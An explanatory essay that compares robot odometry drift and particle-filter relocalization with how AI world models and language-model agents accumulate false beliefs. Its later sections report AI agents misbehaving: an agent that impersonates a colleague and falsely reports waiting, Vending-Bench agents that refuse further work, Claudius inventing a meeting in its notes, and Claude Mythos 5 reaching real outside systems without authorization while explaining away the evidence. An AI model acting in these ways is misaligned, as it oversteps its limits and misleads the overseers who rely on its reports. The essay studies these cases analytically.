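The software then considers several explanations at once by keeping about 200 guesses about the robot's pose. The guesses are called particles, and the method is a particle filter. At each landmark sighting, the software randomly picks about 90% of the particles to follow the odometry and takes the poses of the other 10% from the landmark. Karlsson and colleagues suggest a smaller share for odometry when dead reckoning is less reliable.

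The software weights each guess by how well it fits the evidence that was not used to make it. The weight falls exponentially as a score like the one in the innovation test rises. Leaving aside a scaling factor, a score of 2.5 gives a weight of about 0.29, and a score of 20 gives about 0.00005. The software then draws a new set of guesses at random, favouring those with high weights. In the patent's example with five guesses, the new set has two copies of the best guess, which held 43% of the total weight, and none of the worst.

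This way, the software doesn't have to decide at the first disagreement whether the match or the odometry is wrong. A guess based on a false match will usually fit the next few landmarks badly, and the software will drop it. If the match was right and the odometry wrong, the guess based on the match will fit later landmarks better.

Particle filters can still become overconfident. Repeated redrawing may leave only copies of one guess. Sansoni and Tosetti describe this problem, called particle depletion, as equivalent to the EKF's overconfidence. Taking 10% of the guesses from the landmark at every sighting helps, because about 20 of the 200 then start somewhere other than where the odometry predicts.

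The robot also needs a single position to steer by. *Simultaneous localization and mapping for a mobile robot* (Pack, Lenser and colleagues, 2015), iRobot's particle-filter patent, allows the software to choose a guess by its weight or take a weighted average of several. Averaging works well when the guesses are close together, but if half are in the kitchen and half in the hall, the average may be inside the wall between them.

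Karlsson and colleagues' software also treats a landmark as unreliable and removes it from the map only after about 5 to 10 inconsistent sightings. A sighting is inconsistent if it puts the robot far from where about 90% of the guesses place it, for example more than 2 metres away. Waiting for several is sensible because one or two may mean that the robot has hit something or that someone has moved the robot. But if nearly all the guesses are wrong for long enough, the software could delete a good landmark.

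### The kidnapped robot

Roboticists use the term "kidnapped robot" for a robot that someone has moved without its software registering the move. If you pick up a Roomba in the middle of a clean and put it down four metres away, the odometry records little or no movement because the wheels didn't drive it there. The position estimate and its stated uncertainty therefore don't change. An accelerometer may detect the lift, but it gives a poor estimate of the robot's new position.

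Methods designed for gradual error fail here because they only account for error that grows with the distance driven. With a stated uncertainty of 30 cm, a correct landmark four metres from the estimate scores 160, far above the threshold of 6.63, so the gate rejects it and every other correct landmark in the new place. With a stated uncertainty of one metre, the score would be about 16, which is still too high. A search limited to the area around the old position may not find any landmarks at all.

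To recover, the robot must search the whole map for its position without relying on its last estimate, a process called global relocalization. In the Karlsson patent, the software may save memory by loading only the landmarks in the robot's current area. If a long time passes without a successful match, it temporarily loads the entire map to check whether the robot is somewhere else. A test that only scores matched landmarks would miss this warning sign, because it doesn't register a lack of matches.

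Once the software recognizes a landmark in the new place, it can put some of its guesses there. At first these fit the odometry very badly, because no measured movement explains a jump of four metres. But the old guesses fit the landmark just as badly, so the first sighting may not show which guesses are right. As the robot drives on, the new guesses should fit each landmark it recognizes, while the old ones still don't. If a few of the new guesses remain after the first redraws, they can eventually replace all the old ones.

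*The vSLAM Algorithm for Robust Localization and Mapping* (Karlsson, Di Bernardo and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Evolution Robotics software typically recovers quickly from kidnapping, when the robot is picked up and moved. Karlsson and colleagues developed the algorithm, so this is not independent evidence, but a home is a fairly easy place for a global search. In tests in a typical apartment, the software stored only about 10 to 100 landmarks, and searching them all takes far less work than comparing laser scans from a kilometre of tunnel.

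## Do AI agents accumulate error the way odometry does?

Some AI systems do. The closest match is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next. For example, it might take the current state of a road and an action such as braking, and output the next state. To predict further ahead, the software feeds each output back in as the current state, a procedure called a rollout. A rollout gets no fresh data from outside, so it is a fairly literal form of dead reckoning.

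### How much one step magnifies an old error

Suppose each prediction adds a new error of at most ε, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most L. Starting from a perfectly known state, with e(k) for the error after k steps:

e(k+1) ≤ L × e(k) + ε
e(k) ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

At L = 1 the last expression divides by zero, but the sum before it is simply k × ε. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this type, named after the mathematicians' term for L, the Lipschitz constant. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, prove the version above. With ε = 0.01:

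| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, old errors shrink at each step and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). When L is above 1, the total grows exponentially. The totals in the three cases are still close after ten steps, so a short test is weak evidence of how much error a long rollout will accumulate.

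Odometry has L close to 1. If a Roomba's position estimate is 10 cm too far left and the software measures the next movement perfectly, the estimate stays 10 cm off. Heading errors make the sideways error grow faster than the distance traveled, but existing heading and position errors don't increase the heading error. The total error therefore grows as a power of the distance, not exponentially.

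World models have no such guarantee. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) says that L is normally above 1 in chaotic systems and in tasks with a lot of contact between objects. In billiards, for example, a small error in the angle of a shot grows with every collision.

Bhand and Joshi measured the magnification in small world models. They rolled pairs of states forward 20 steps and divided each pair's final distance by its initial distance. For Moving-MNIST, videos of handwritten digits moving around a blank background, the 95th percentile of that ratio was about 5, or roughly 8% growth per step. When they also trained the model so that its predictions up to 20 steps ahead matched the real frames, the ratio fell to about 1.01 and the prediction error halved.

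The same training never got the average ratio below 1 for a simulated pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, or real video of people moving. Even so, the pendulum model's error was only around 0.0001 after 20 steps. A large L adds little error over a short rollout if there is hardly any error to multiply. The ratios came from sampled pairs, so they can't rule out worse magnification elsewhere.

### Drift in generated video

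Video world models generate a scene in short chunks, each based on the chunks before it. *HorizonDrive* (2026) tracked image quality over 19 chunks of simulated driving. Quality worsened steadily in a competing model, Self-Forcing++, but stayed level in HorizonDrive's model, which was trained to recover from its own flawed output. In terms of the bound, that training seems to push L below 1, though image quality is only a stand-in for error, since a sharp image can still show a road bending the wrong way.

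*LongForcing* (2026) found that the error in the model's compressed representation of the video kept growing after the rollout passed the length of the training clips, and that it had a consistent direction in each channel. This is closer to the error from a worn wheel than to random noise, so it builds up over a long video instead of cancelling.

*StableWorld* (2026) found that generated video rarely collapsed when the scene changed often, but that within a single scene, small differences between frames built up until the picture degraded severely. Staying in one room helps a Roomba because it keeps seeing its old landmarks, but a video model's old frames are its own output and can contain its errors. *StableWorld* reduced the problem by comparing the geometry of frames before dropping the earliest ones from memory. Those frames carry the least accumulated error, like a landmark recorded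 in the first minute of a clean.

Nobody can yet give a general rate at which these errors grow. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) found that papers measure video drift in ways that aren't comparable, and found no analysis of how fast the drift could grow in the worst case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists periodic returns to observed evidence, the equivalent of landmark correction, among the remedies.

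### Counting independent mistakes

A language-model agent gets real output back when it runs a command, so it doesn't rely only on its own predictions. Errors come in when the model misreads that output, assumes something it never checked, or loses track of a fact it read earlier.

The simplest model treats each step as an independent chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it gets n steps right with probability p^n. At 0.99 per step, that is 37% after 100 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a given level. For a 50% chance, it is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or 69 steps. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 693, so a small gain in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the jobs an agent can finish.

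Ord proposed a continuous version in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which the agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. Every agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long. Ord has since concluded instead that the risk probably falls as a task goes on (2026, quoted in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

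Zhao shows that curves of success against task length can't support that conclusion either. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 10% a minute and the other half 1%. Up to 10 minutes, the combined curve matches a failure rate of about 4.5% a minute. Between 40 and 80 minutes, it matches a rate of 1.1%, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at those lengths. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as a task goes on, even though it is constant in every task.

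Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short and a long task by having two open reasoning models do the same task at two lengths, one double the other. In all four experiments, average accuracy on the shared opening steps was lower in the longer version. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A single value of p is therefore misleading, because accuracy at step 5 can depend on how many steps remain. In odometry, by contrast, how much a wheel slips in the first metre doesn't depend on the length of the planned route.

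*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) presents an experiment as a challenge to the p^n formula. Pai and Xian had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a cryptographic checksum, through 196 tool calls, copying four large numbers from call to call. MD5 scrambles its input so thoroughly that a single wrong digit ruins the answer. If the model has a 0.99 chance of getting each call right, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. The model succeeded in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, or 62%.

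That doesn't refute the formula, because the formula also gives 62% if each call is 99.75% accurate. The figure also leaves out 71 runs that never produced an answer. Some of these were aborted development runs, but counting all of them would reduce the success rate to 20%. Where the model failed is better evidence against independence, because independent errors would not keep falling on the same rounds. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64 rounds, and none of the successful runs did.

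### Falling into a false belief and getting out again

The formula p^n also assumes that an agent never recovers. A two-state model drops this assumption. For a single belief, such as "the tests pass", the agent is either right or wrong. At each step, a right belief becomes wrong with probability a, and a wrong belief becomes right with probability r. If the agent starts out right:

chance of being wrong at step n = a/(a + r) × (1 − (1 − a − r)^n)

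In the long run the agent is wrong a/(a + r) of the time. With a = 0.01:

| Recovery per step (r) | Average length of a false belief | Wrong at step 100 | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 43% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 9% | 9% |

The top row is the independent-error model, which has no recovery. In all three rows, the belief has a 63% chance of having been wrong at least once by step 100. Most of the difference between the rows comes from how long the false belief lasts. At r = 0.1, doubling the rate of new mistakes raises the long-run figure only from 9% to 17%, while cutting the recovery rate tenfold, to 0.01, raises it to 50%.

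An agent in the two-state model is more like a kidnapped robot than a drifting one. A drifting robot's error grows with the distance it travels, so its software can predict roughly how large the error is. In the two-state model, the belief changes from completely right to completely wrong in one step, and nothing about the previous step gives a warning. The Kalman correction, which moves an estimate part of the way towards a new reading, has no obvious use here because there is nothing halfway between having sent an email and not having sent it. The agent has to discard the old belief and replace it, much as a kidnapped robot has to search its whole map.

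*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of messaging Alex, the agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Its belief that it had asked Alex was false as soon as the message went out, rather than getting slightly worse every turn. The agent never checked this belief, although two later observations showed evidence of the mistake.

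The comparison with kidnapping is imperfect because someone else moves the kidnapped robot, whereas this agent caused its own error. Some beliefs do behave like odometry. If an agent keeps a running total of a budget and adds one item wrongly, the total stays wrong by that amount even if it adds everything else correctly, so L = 1.

#### How often do agents recover?

The two-state model's results depend heavily on r, which has no clean measurement, though *ReflectPO* (2026) comes closest. It ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of multi-turn tool tasks and used a larger model to mark the mistakes. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. Both percentages cover whole runs, so neither is a value of r. If an average of 20 steps remained after each mistake, 18.7% would correspond to an r of about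 0.01, the value in the middle row of the table.

Wang and colleagues found even less recovery in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the false state.

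These numbers make r look like zero, but the sample contains only failures, so it excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed. A language model, Claude, also did the annotation. The useful finding is that evidence of the mistake was usually already in the record. A robot's software automatically compares every recognized landmark with its estimate, but nothing forces an agent to compare what it has just read with what it already believes.

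The value of r also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that picked each step by local reasoning rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that compared the later consequences of several options recovered consistently, no matter when the first mistake happened. The test environments were fully predictable, which makes looking ahead much easier than on a real job. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which covers natural failures in runs of 20 to 200 steps, also describes the first mistake as the one that determines the run's outcome.

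### When the right fact is already in view

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a failure they call state drift, where the relevant fact is in the text the model is reading but the agent acts on an old or incomplete version of it. The name is a little confusing next to odometry, because the definition doesn't require the error to grow.

To separate state drift from other failures, Fan and colleagues had language models judge each wrong answer with an ordered set of rules. The judge stops at the first one that applies:

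1. If the fact was missing from the context, the failure is one of retrieval.
2. If the reference answer is badly defined, the fault lies with the benchmark.
3. If the answer doesn't address what the question asked for, the agent failed to comprehend it.
4. If the answer is correct but in the wrong format, it is a format error.
5. If the agent should have declined to answer but made something up, it failed to abstain.
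6. If the agent used the current fact but drew the wrong inference, it reasoned badly.

A failure counts as state drift only if none of these apply and the answer matches an outdated or wrongly scoped version of a fact that was still in force. A second pass then tried to move each remaining case into another category and succeeded for 32% to 47% of them.

The cleanest test used questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judges from two model families both classed 16 of the 36 as state drift, which is 44% of the failures and about 5% of all the questions. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the 44% figure runs from 30% to 60%. Human annotators tended to find less state drift than the judges, so 44% is probably an overestimate.

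One of the 16 involves fish tanks. A user briefly mentions a 1-gallon tank for a friend's child, and later talks at length about a 5-gallon and a 20-gallon tank. The question is how many tanks the user has, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid". The model answered two instead of three. It left out the tank that had been mentioned only briefly, even though the question referred to it, and did not drift gradually to the wrong count.

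More reasoning didn't clearly help. On 50 questions that drew on several conversations, accuracy was 84% with the model's reasoning trace switched off and 76% with it on. Turning reasoning on corrected three wrong answers and made seven right ones wrong, including the answer to the fish-tank question. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.34), so the result doesn't show that reasoning hurts accuracy.

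Keeping an explicit record of the current state helped more, at least on the benchmark that Fan and colleagues built for the purpose. Their method, StateMem, marks old facts as replaced and flags anything that depended on them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reached 36% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative. A lighter version asks the model to write out how each relevant value has changed before it answers. Adding this version to six existing memory systems raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points. A control prompt of similar length and cost produced part of that gain, and the explicit tracking accounted for the remaining 15 to 32 points.

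Fan and colleagues take the contrast with the reasoning test as a sign that these failures come from maintaining the state, not from too little reasoning. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. On LongMemEval, where they tested reasoning, the lighter version raised the same model's accuracy by an average of about 21 points, but the control prompt raised it nearly as much. The explicit tracking itself changed accuracy by between −5 and +5 points. The large effect appears on a benchmark of deliberate traps that closely match the method's rules.

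Longer conversations also didn't always produce more errors. Given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 13% of questions correctly in conversations of about 165 turns and 17% in conversations of about 600. StateMem's accuracy fell from 41% to 30%. The two sets had different questions, so these results don't measure how error grows with length, but they don't support a steady rise like that of odometry.

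### How long does a wrong state last?

In *World Model Science*, a study from September 2026, Song and Cai (2027) follow the error through each run. At every step, they reconstruct the world state implied by the agent's record and compare it with the benchmark's true state. The components of the state include task progress, beliefs about the environment and the current plan. The error is the square root of the weighted sum of the squared differences in each component. They call 1 minus this error fidelity.

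In simulated customer-service work for a shop, wrong states came in longer and larger bursts than independent errors with the same average rate would produce. A two-state model captured more of this persistence, although other statistical models also fitted parts of the data. This is decent support for using a and r instead of p^n.

Song and Cai also report an "escape probability" of 0.97 for wrong states and 0.82 for successful ones in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household tasks. They conclude that agents leave wrong beliefs easily. But they don't formally define the quantity, so it isn't clear whether 0.97 is the chance of leaving in one step or over some longer period.

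It would therefore be a mistake to use 0.97 as r in the two-state model. If both figures were chances per step, and "successful" meant having a true belief, the agent would be wrong about 46% of the time and would change state at nearly every step, which matches neither slow drift nor a locked-in estimate. False beliefs are also easy to detect in ALFWorld. An agent that expects a mug in a cupboard finds out whether it is there as soon as it opens the door, while the agent waiting for Alex Turner had no comparable way to check its belief.

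In other tasks, agents kept taking valid actions while their beliefs about the state were badly wrong. Song and Cai measure this gap by subtracting fidelity from the validity of the current action, which is 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if not. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the gap reached 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions, so average fidelity at those points was at most about 0.14. In airline customer service, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. This is silent divergence, in which a belief has become false but the agent receives no error message. A check that only tests whether each action is valid would miss it.

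The study also suggests that error in these agents doesn't grow exponentially. In a controlled puzzle, Song and Cai compared pairs of runs and measured how far a difference between them spread. It spread much further when steps depended on earlier steps, but it levelled off after an average of 7 to 12 steps. A finite puzzle has only so many facts to get wrong, whereas a robot's position error can keep growing as long as the robot has floor to cross.

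### When past mistakes cause new ones

In both the independent-error and the two-state model, the chance of a new mistake stays the same throughout the run. Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does, using a task that is almost pure dead reckoning. The prompt gives the language model a dictionary of common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives a word and has to add its value to a running sum. The prompt contains the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to execute the plan.

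Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as well. Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so an error carried forward from an earlier sum didn't count as a new one.

To test whether accuracy fell because of the conversation's length or the model's earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced its past answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they too did worse when the history contained errors.

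Odometry lacks this feedback. A wheel slips because of the carpet, and it doesn't slip more because the software's estimate is already wrong. To see what the feedback could do, suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of error per turn and each past mistake adds another percentage point. If m is the expected number of mistakes so far:

m(k+1) = 1.01 × m(k) + 0.01

This is the compounding formula with L = 1.01. After 100 turns, the expected number of mistakes is 1.7 instead of 1, and after 300 turns it is about 19 instead of 3. Self-conditioning could turn the steady error accumulation of odometry into exponential growth. However, these numbers are invented, and Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers, not the count. If the risk depends on the share, mistakes may still grow in proportion to the number of turns, but at a faster rate.

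#### Does reasoning fix it?

Sinha and colleagues found that when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which suggests that the models worked out each new sum without relying on them, unlike dead reckoning, which calculates each position from the previous one. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models that didn't reason, but this only works when the task doesn't need the older turns.

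Hiding past text from an agent can also hurt its performance, because that text can contain state the agent needs as well as mistakes that mislead it. In Pai and Xian's checksum experiment, the model succeeded only when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning in context.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning doesn't always protect models from errors in their context. They gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions and told the models to check these first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of hard competition problems, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 52% to 18% when it was shown one wrong draft. Labelling the draft as wrong didn't remove the effect. In a number puzzle, where software can compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts were more similar to the wrong draft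 than attempts made from scratch were.

The stronger models' scores fell much less. On the same competition problems, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro didn't change. Elsewhere, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by at most about six points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about four. Cheng and colleagues showed a model wrong answers to the problem it was solving, while Sinha and colleagues showed it wrong answers to earlier steps. An agent that retries a failed command is closer to the *Contextual Drag* experiment, and an agent that works through a list is closer to the running sum.

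Other results suggest that the influence is fairly broad. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "yes" or "no" in a model's own earlier turn and found that this shifted its answer to a different question. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models took a difficult science test after seeing wrong answers, and more than 75% of their own wrong answers repeated one they had seen. The models also became more confident after seeing answers in the context, including wrong ones. This looks much like the overconfident filter whose stated uncertainty shrinks each time it counts the same bad landmark.

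Some of the rise in errors doesn't depend on past mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that late in a run, after many codes had accumulated, models more often reported new codes as already seen.

How much this matters on real jobs is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs from three agent benchmarks for descriptions of agents repeating their mistakes, and estimated that about 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is suggestive, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

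### No centimetres and no noise figure

A position estimate that is 60 cm off is twice as wrong as one that is 30 cm off. Errors in an agent's beliefs can't be measured this way. Wrongly believing that a server is a test server may be harmless or disastrous, and it is hard to say whether that is a bigger error than getting three dates wrong.

Song and Cai had to construct a distance. They sensibly fixed the weights before looking at the outcomes and left out any component they couldn't observe. But they took the true state from simulator logs, databases and benchmark answers, which an agent on a real job doesn't have for comparison. Different weights would also give different distances, so a fidelity of 0.8 in one task doesn't mean the same as 0.8 in another.

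Robots also have a noise model. An engineer can drive one down a hallway twenty times, measure where it ends up, and work out how uncertain each movement is. These measurements supply the P and R for the correction formula and the gate. The filters that Rønning and colleagues tested had badly wrong uncertainty values, but those values could at least be checked against the truth. For an agent, nobody knows how much the chance of a false belief should rise with each step, so there is no equivalent of the gate's 6.63 threshold.

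Repeated runs might provide a rough substitute. Zhao shows that running each task several times reveals things about the risk of failure that single runs can't. But the method assumes that the runs are independent and that the opening steps are equally hard whatever the length of the task, and Zhao found the second assumption false for both models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliable such agents are. There is no equivalent for agents of Kleeman's formula, which can predict how far off course a robot will be after 100 metres.

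## What happens when an agent is wrong about its own situation?

The two-state model treats a false belief as either present or absent. It leaves out how an agent forms the belief and how it responds to evidence against it. Three documented cases show both, and evidence of the truth was available in each. In a simulated shop, agents thought deliveries had arrived when they hadn't. In a real shop, an agent thought it was a person. In a set of security tests, models treated the real internet as a simulation.

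### Vending-Bench: stock that had not arrived

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language-model agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered stock by email, and another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, filled the machine and collected the cash on the first agent's instructions. The steps are easy individually but difficult to keep up for months of simulated time.

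A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually took about 25 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 5 to 10 hours of real time. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and read them back. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. However, the model sold nothing in one of its runs.

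The failures usually began with a small mistake about delivery times. The agent assumed that goods were in storage by the morning of the expected arrival date in the supplier's confirmation email, and told its helper to stock the machine. The goods sometimes came later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited for the email that announced each arrival or checked the storage inventory again that evening, but it often looked for a bigger problem instead.

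In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also got a rule wrong. It believed that ten days without sales would end the business, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee, and it announced that the business had closed. The $2 fee still came out of its account every day, which was good evidence that the business was open, but the agent treated the fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. Each new false belief explained a problem that the previous one had created. The agent then refused to do any more work, and the run ended without the agent correcting its belief that the business had closed.

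Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its legal deadlines from 30 days to one second. By then, the goods had long since arrived and the model had, by its own count, paid 77 days of fees.

Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar mistake. At message 245, it declared that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It asked the helper to try again and made some sales.

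#### Did a full context window cause the failures?

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the agents failed because their context had filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token memory became full. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that longer input could not be the only cause.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from nine averages and depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but would not have filled its memory until day 111. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.81. Even 0.81 wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, because an agent that gets through simulated days quickly will tend to fill its memory and stop selling on later days.

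The gaps between when each model's memory filled and when it stopped selling are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. An agent can misread a delivery date on any day, whether or not its memory is full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less, so losing old messages doesn't seem to be the main problem either.

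#### How later models score

These models are now old. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' harder successor, agents run the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and deliveries may be late. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline.

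Epoch AI, a research organization, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The gap between that figure and what models earn may have little to do with false beliefs, since a model can also lose money by haggling badly. But models still hold false beliefs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions in passing that models "misremember prices all the time". The best models also make these mistakes but keep trading afterward.

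### Project Vend: the shopkeeper in a blue blazer

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops Claude, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

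According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, on the afternoon of 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed out the error, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract in person. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

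Claudius had evidence that it was not a person. Its instructions included the words "You are a digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it. Employees also told it that a language model can't wear clothes or make a delivery. Claudius reacted to these objections by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius worked out that it was 1 April, then wrote in its notes that it had met with Anthropic security and learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to work.

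Claudius's recovery was comparable to a robot's software matching a landmark that didn't exist and reaching the right pose by chance. It is therefore poor evidence that the employees' corrections worked. The recovery also left an invented meeting in Claudius's notes, which were its record of its own past. If someone had asked Claudius that afternoon whether it was a person, it would probably have answered correctly but still been wrong about how it had found out.

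Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, which may have contributed. For example, Claudius had been told in its instructions that its messages were emails, but they went through Slack.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December account of the shop's second phase, describes no further identity episode. In that phase the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and new instructions, so it is impossible to tell which change helped, or whether the episode would have recurred without them. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them.

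Claudius still accepted some claims without checking. During a vote on a name for a new "CEO" agent, an employee said, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius believed it. It then confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The CEO agent that Anthropic installed was not much of a safeguard. It ran on the same model, had many of the same blind spots, and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

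### The 2026 security tests: a false starting point

The shop agents started with a roughly correct picture of their situation and lost it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes models whose instructions contained a false statement. The models were doing exercises that required finding secret information on a fictional target's computers. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems.

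The instructions were partly right, because the exercises were simulated, but they became dangerously wrong once a model reached systems outside the exercise. This error is more like a Roomba starting with the wrong pose and too tight a gate than one accumulating drift.

#### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. At action 81, it noted that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

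Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, from July, gives two of the model's reasons for thinking the systems were staged. The model didn't recognize the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the 2026 date on the systems as proof, although the date was correct.

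In July, Anthropic thought the models' belief was arguably reasonable, given their instructions. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased. To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only 1%, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the evidence, but it rarely did so when it could see its own earlier reasoning.

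The model's stated confidence that it was not affecting real systems also grew. At many points in the record, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250, and to nearly zero after the software first condensed the model's context. After the second condensation it rose to about 40%, which suggests that the text in the model's context mattered at least as much as the evidence it had gathered.

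Comparing Mythos 5 to an overtight gate slightly understates the problem. A gate only discards contrary readings, but Mythos 5 often counted them as evidence for its belief. After finding many real internet domains, it remarked on how elaborate the simulation was. An agent that treats every contradiction as support will become more confident the longer it is wrong.

Correcting a Roomba's pose estimate changes where it drives, but changing Mythos 5's stated belief about its situation didn't reliably change its actions. At one decision point, Anthropic edited the record to include stronger signs that the target was a real system. In about 88% of replays, up from 11%, the model then said the target might be real, but it took the next out-of-bounds step about as often as before.

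Mythos 5 may not have fully believed its statements that its surroundings were simulated. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, these tools detected a signal that the surroundings were real. The tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

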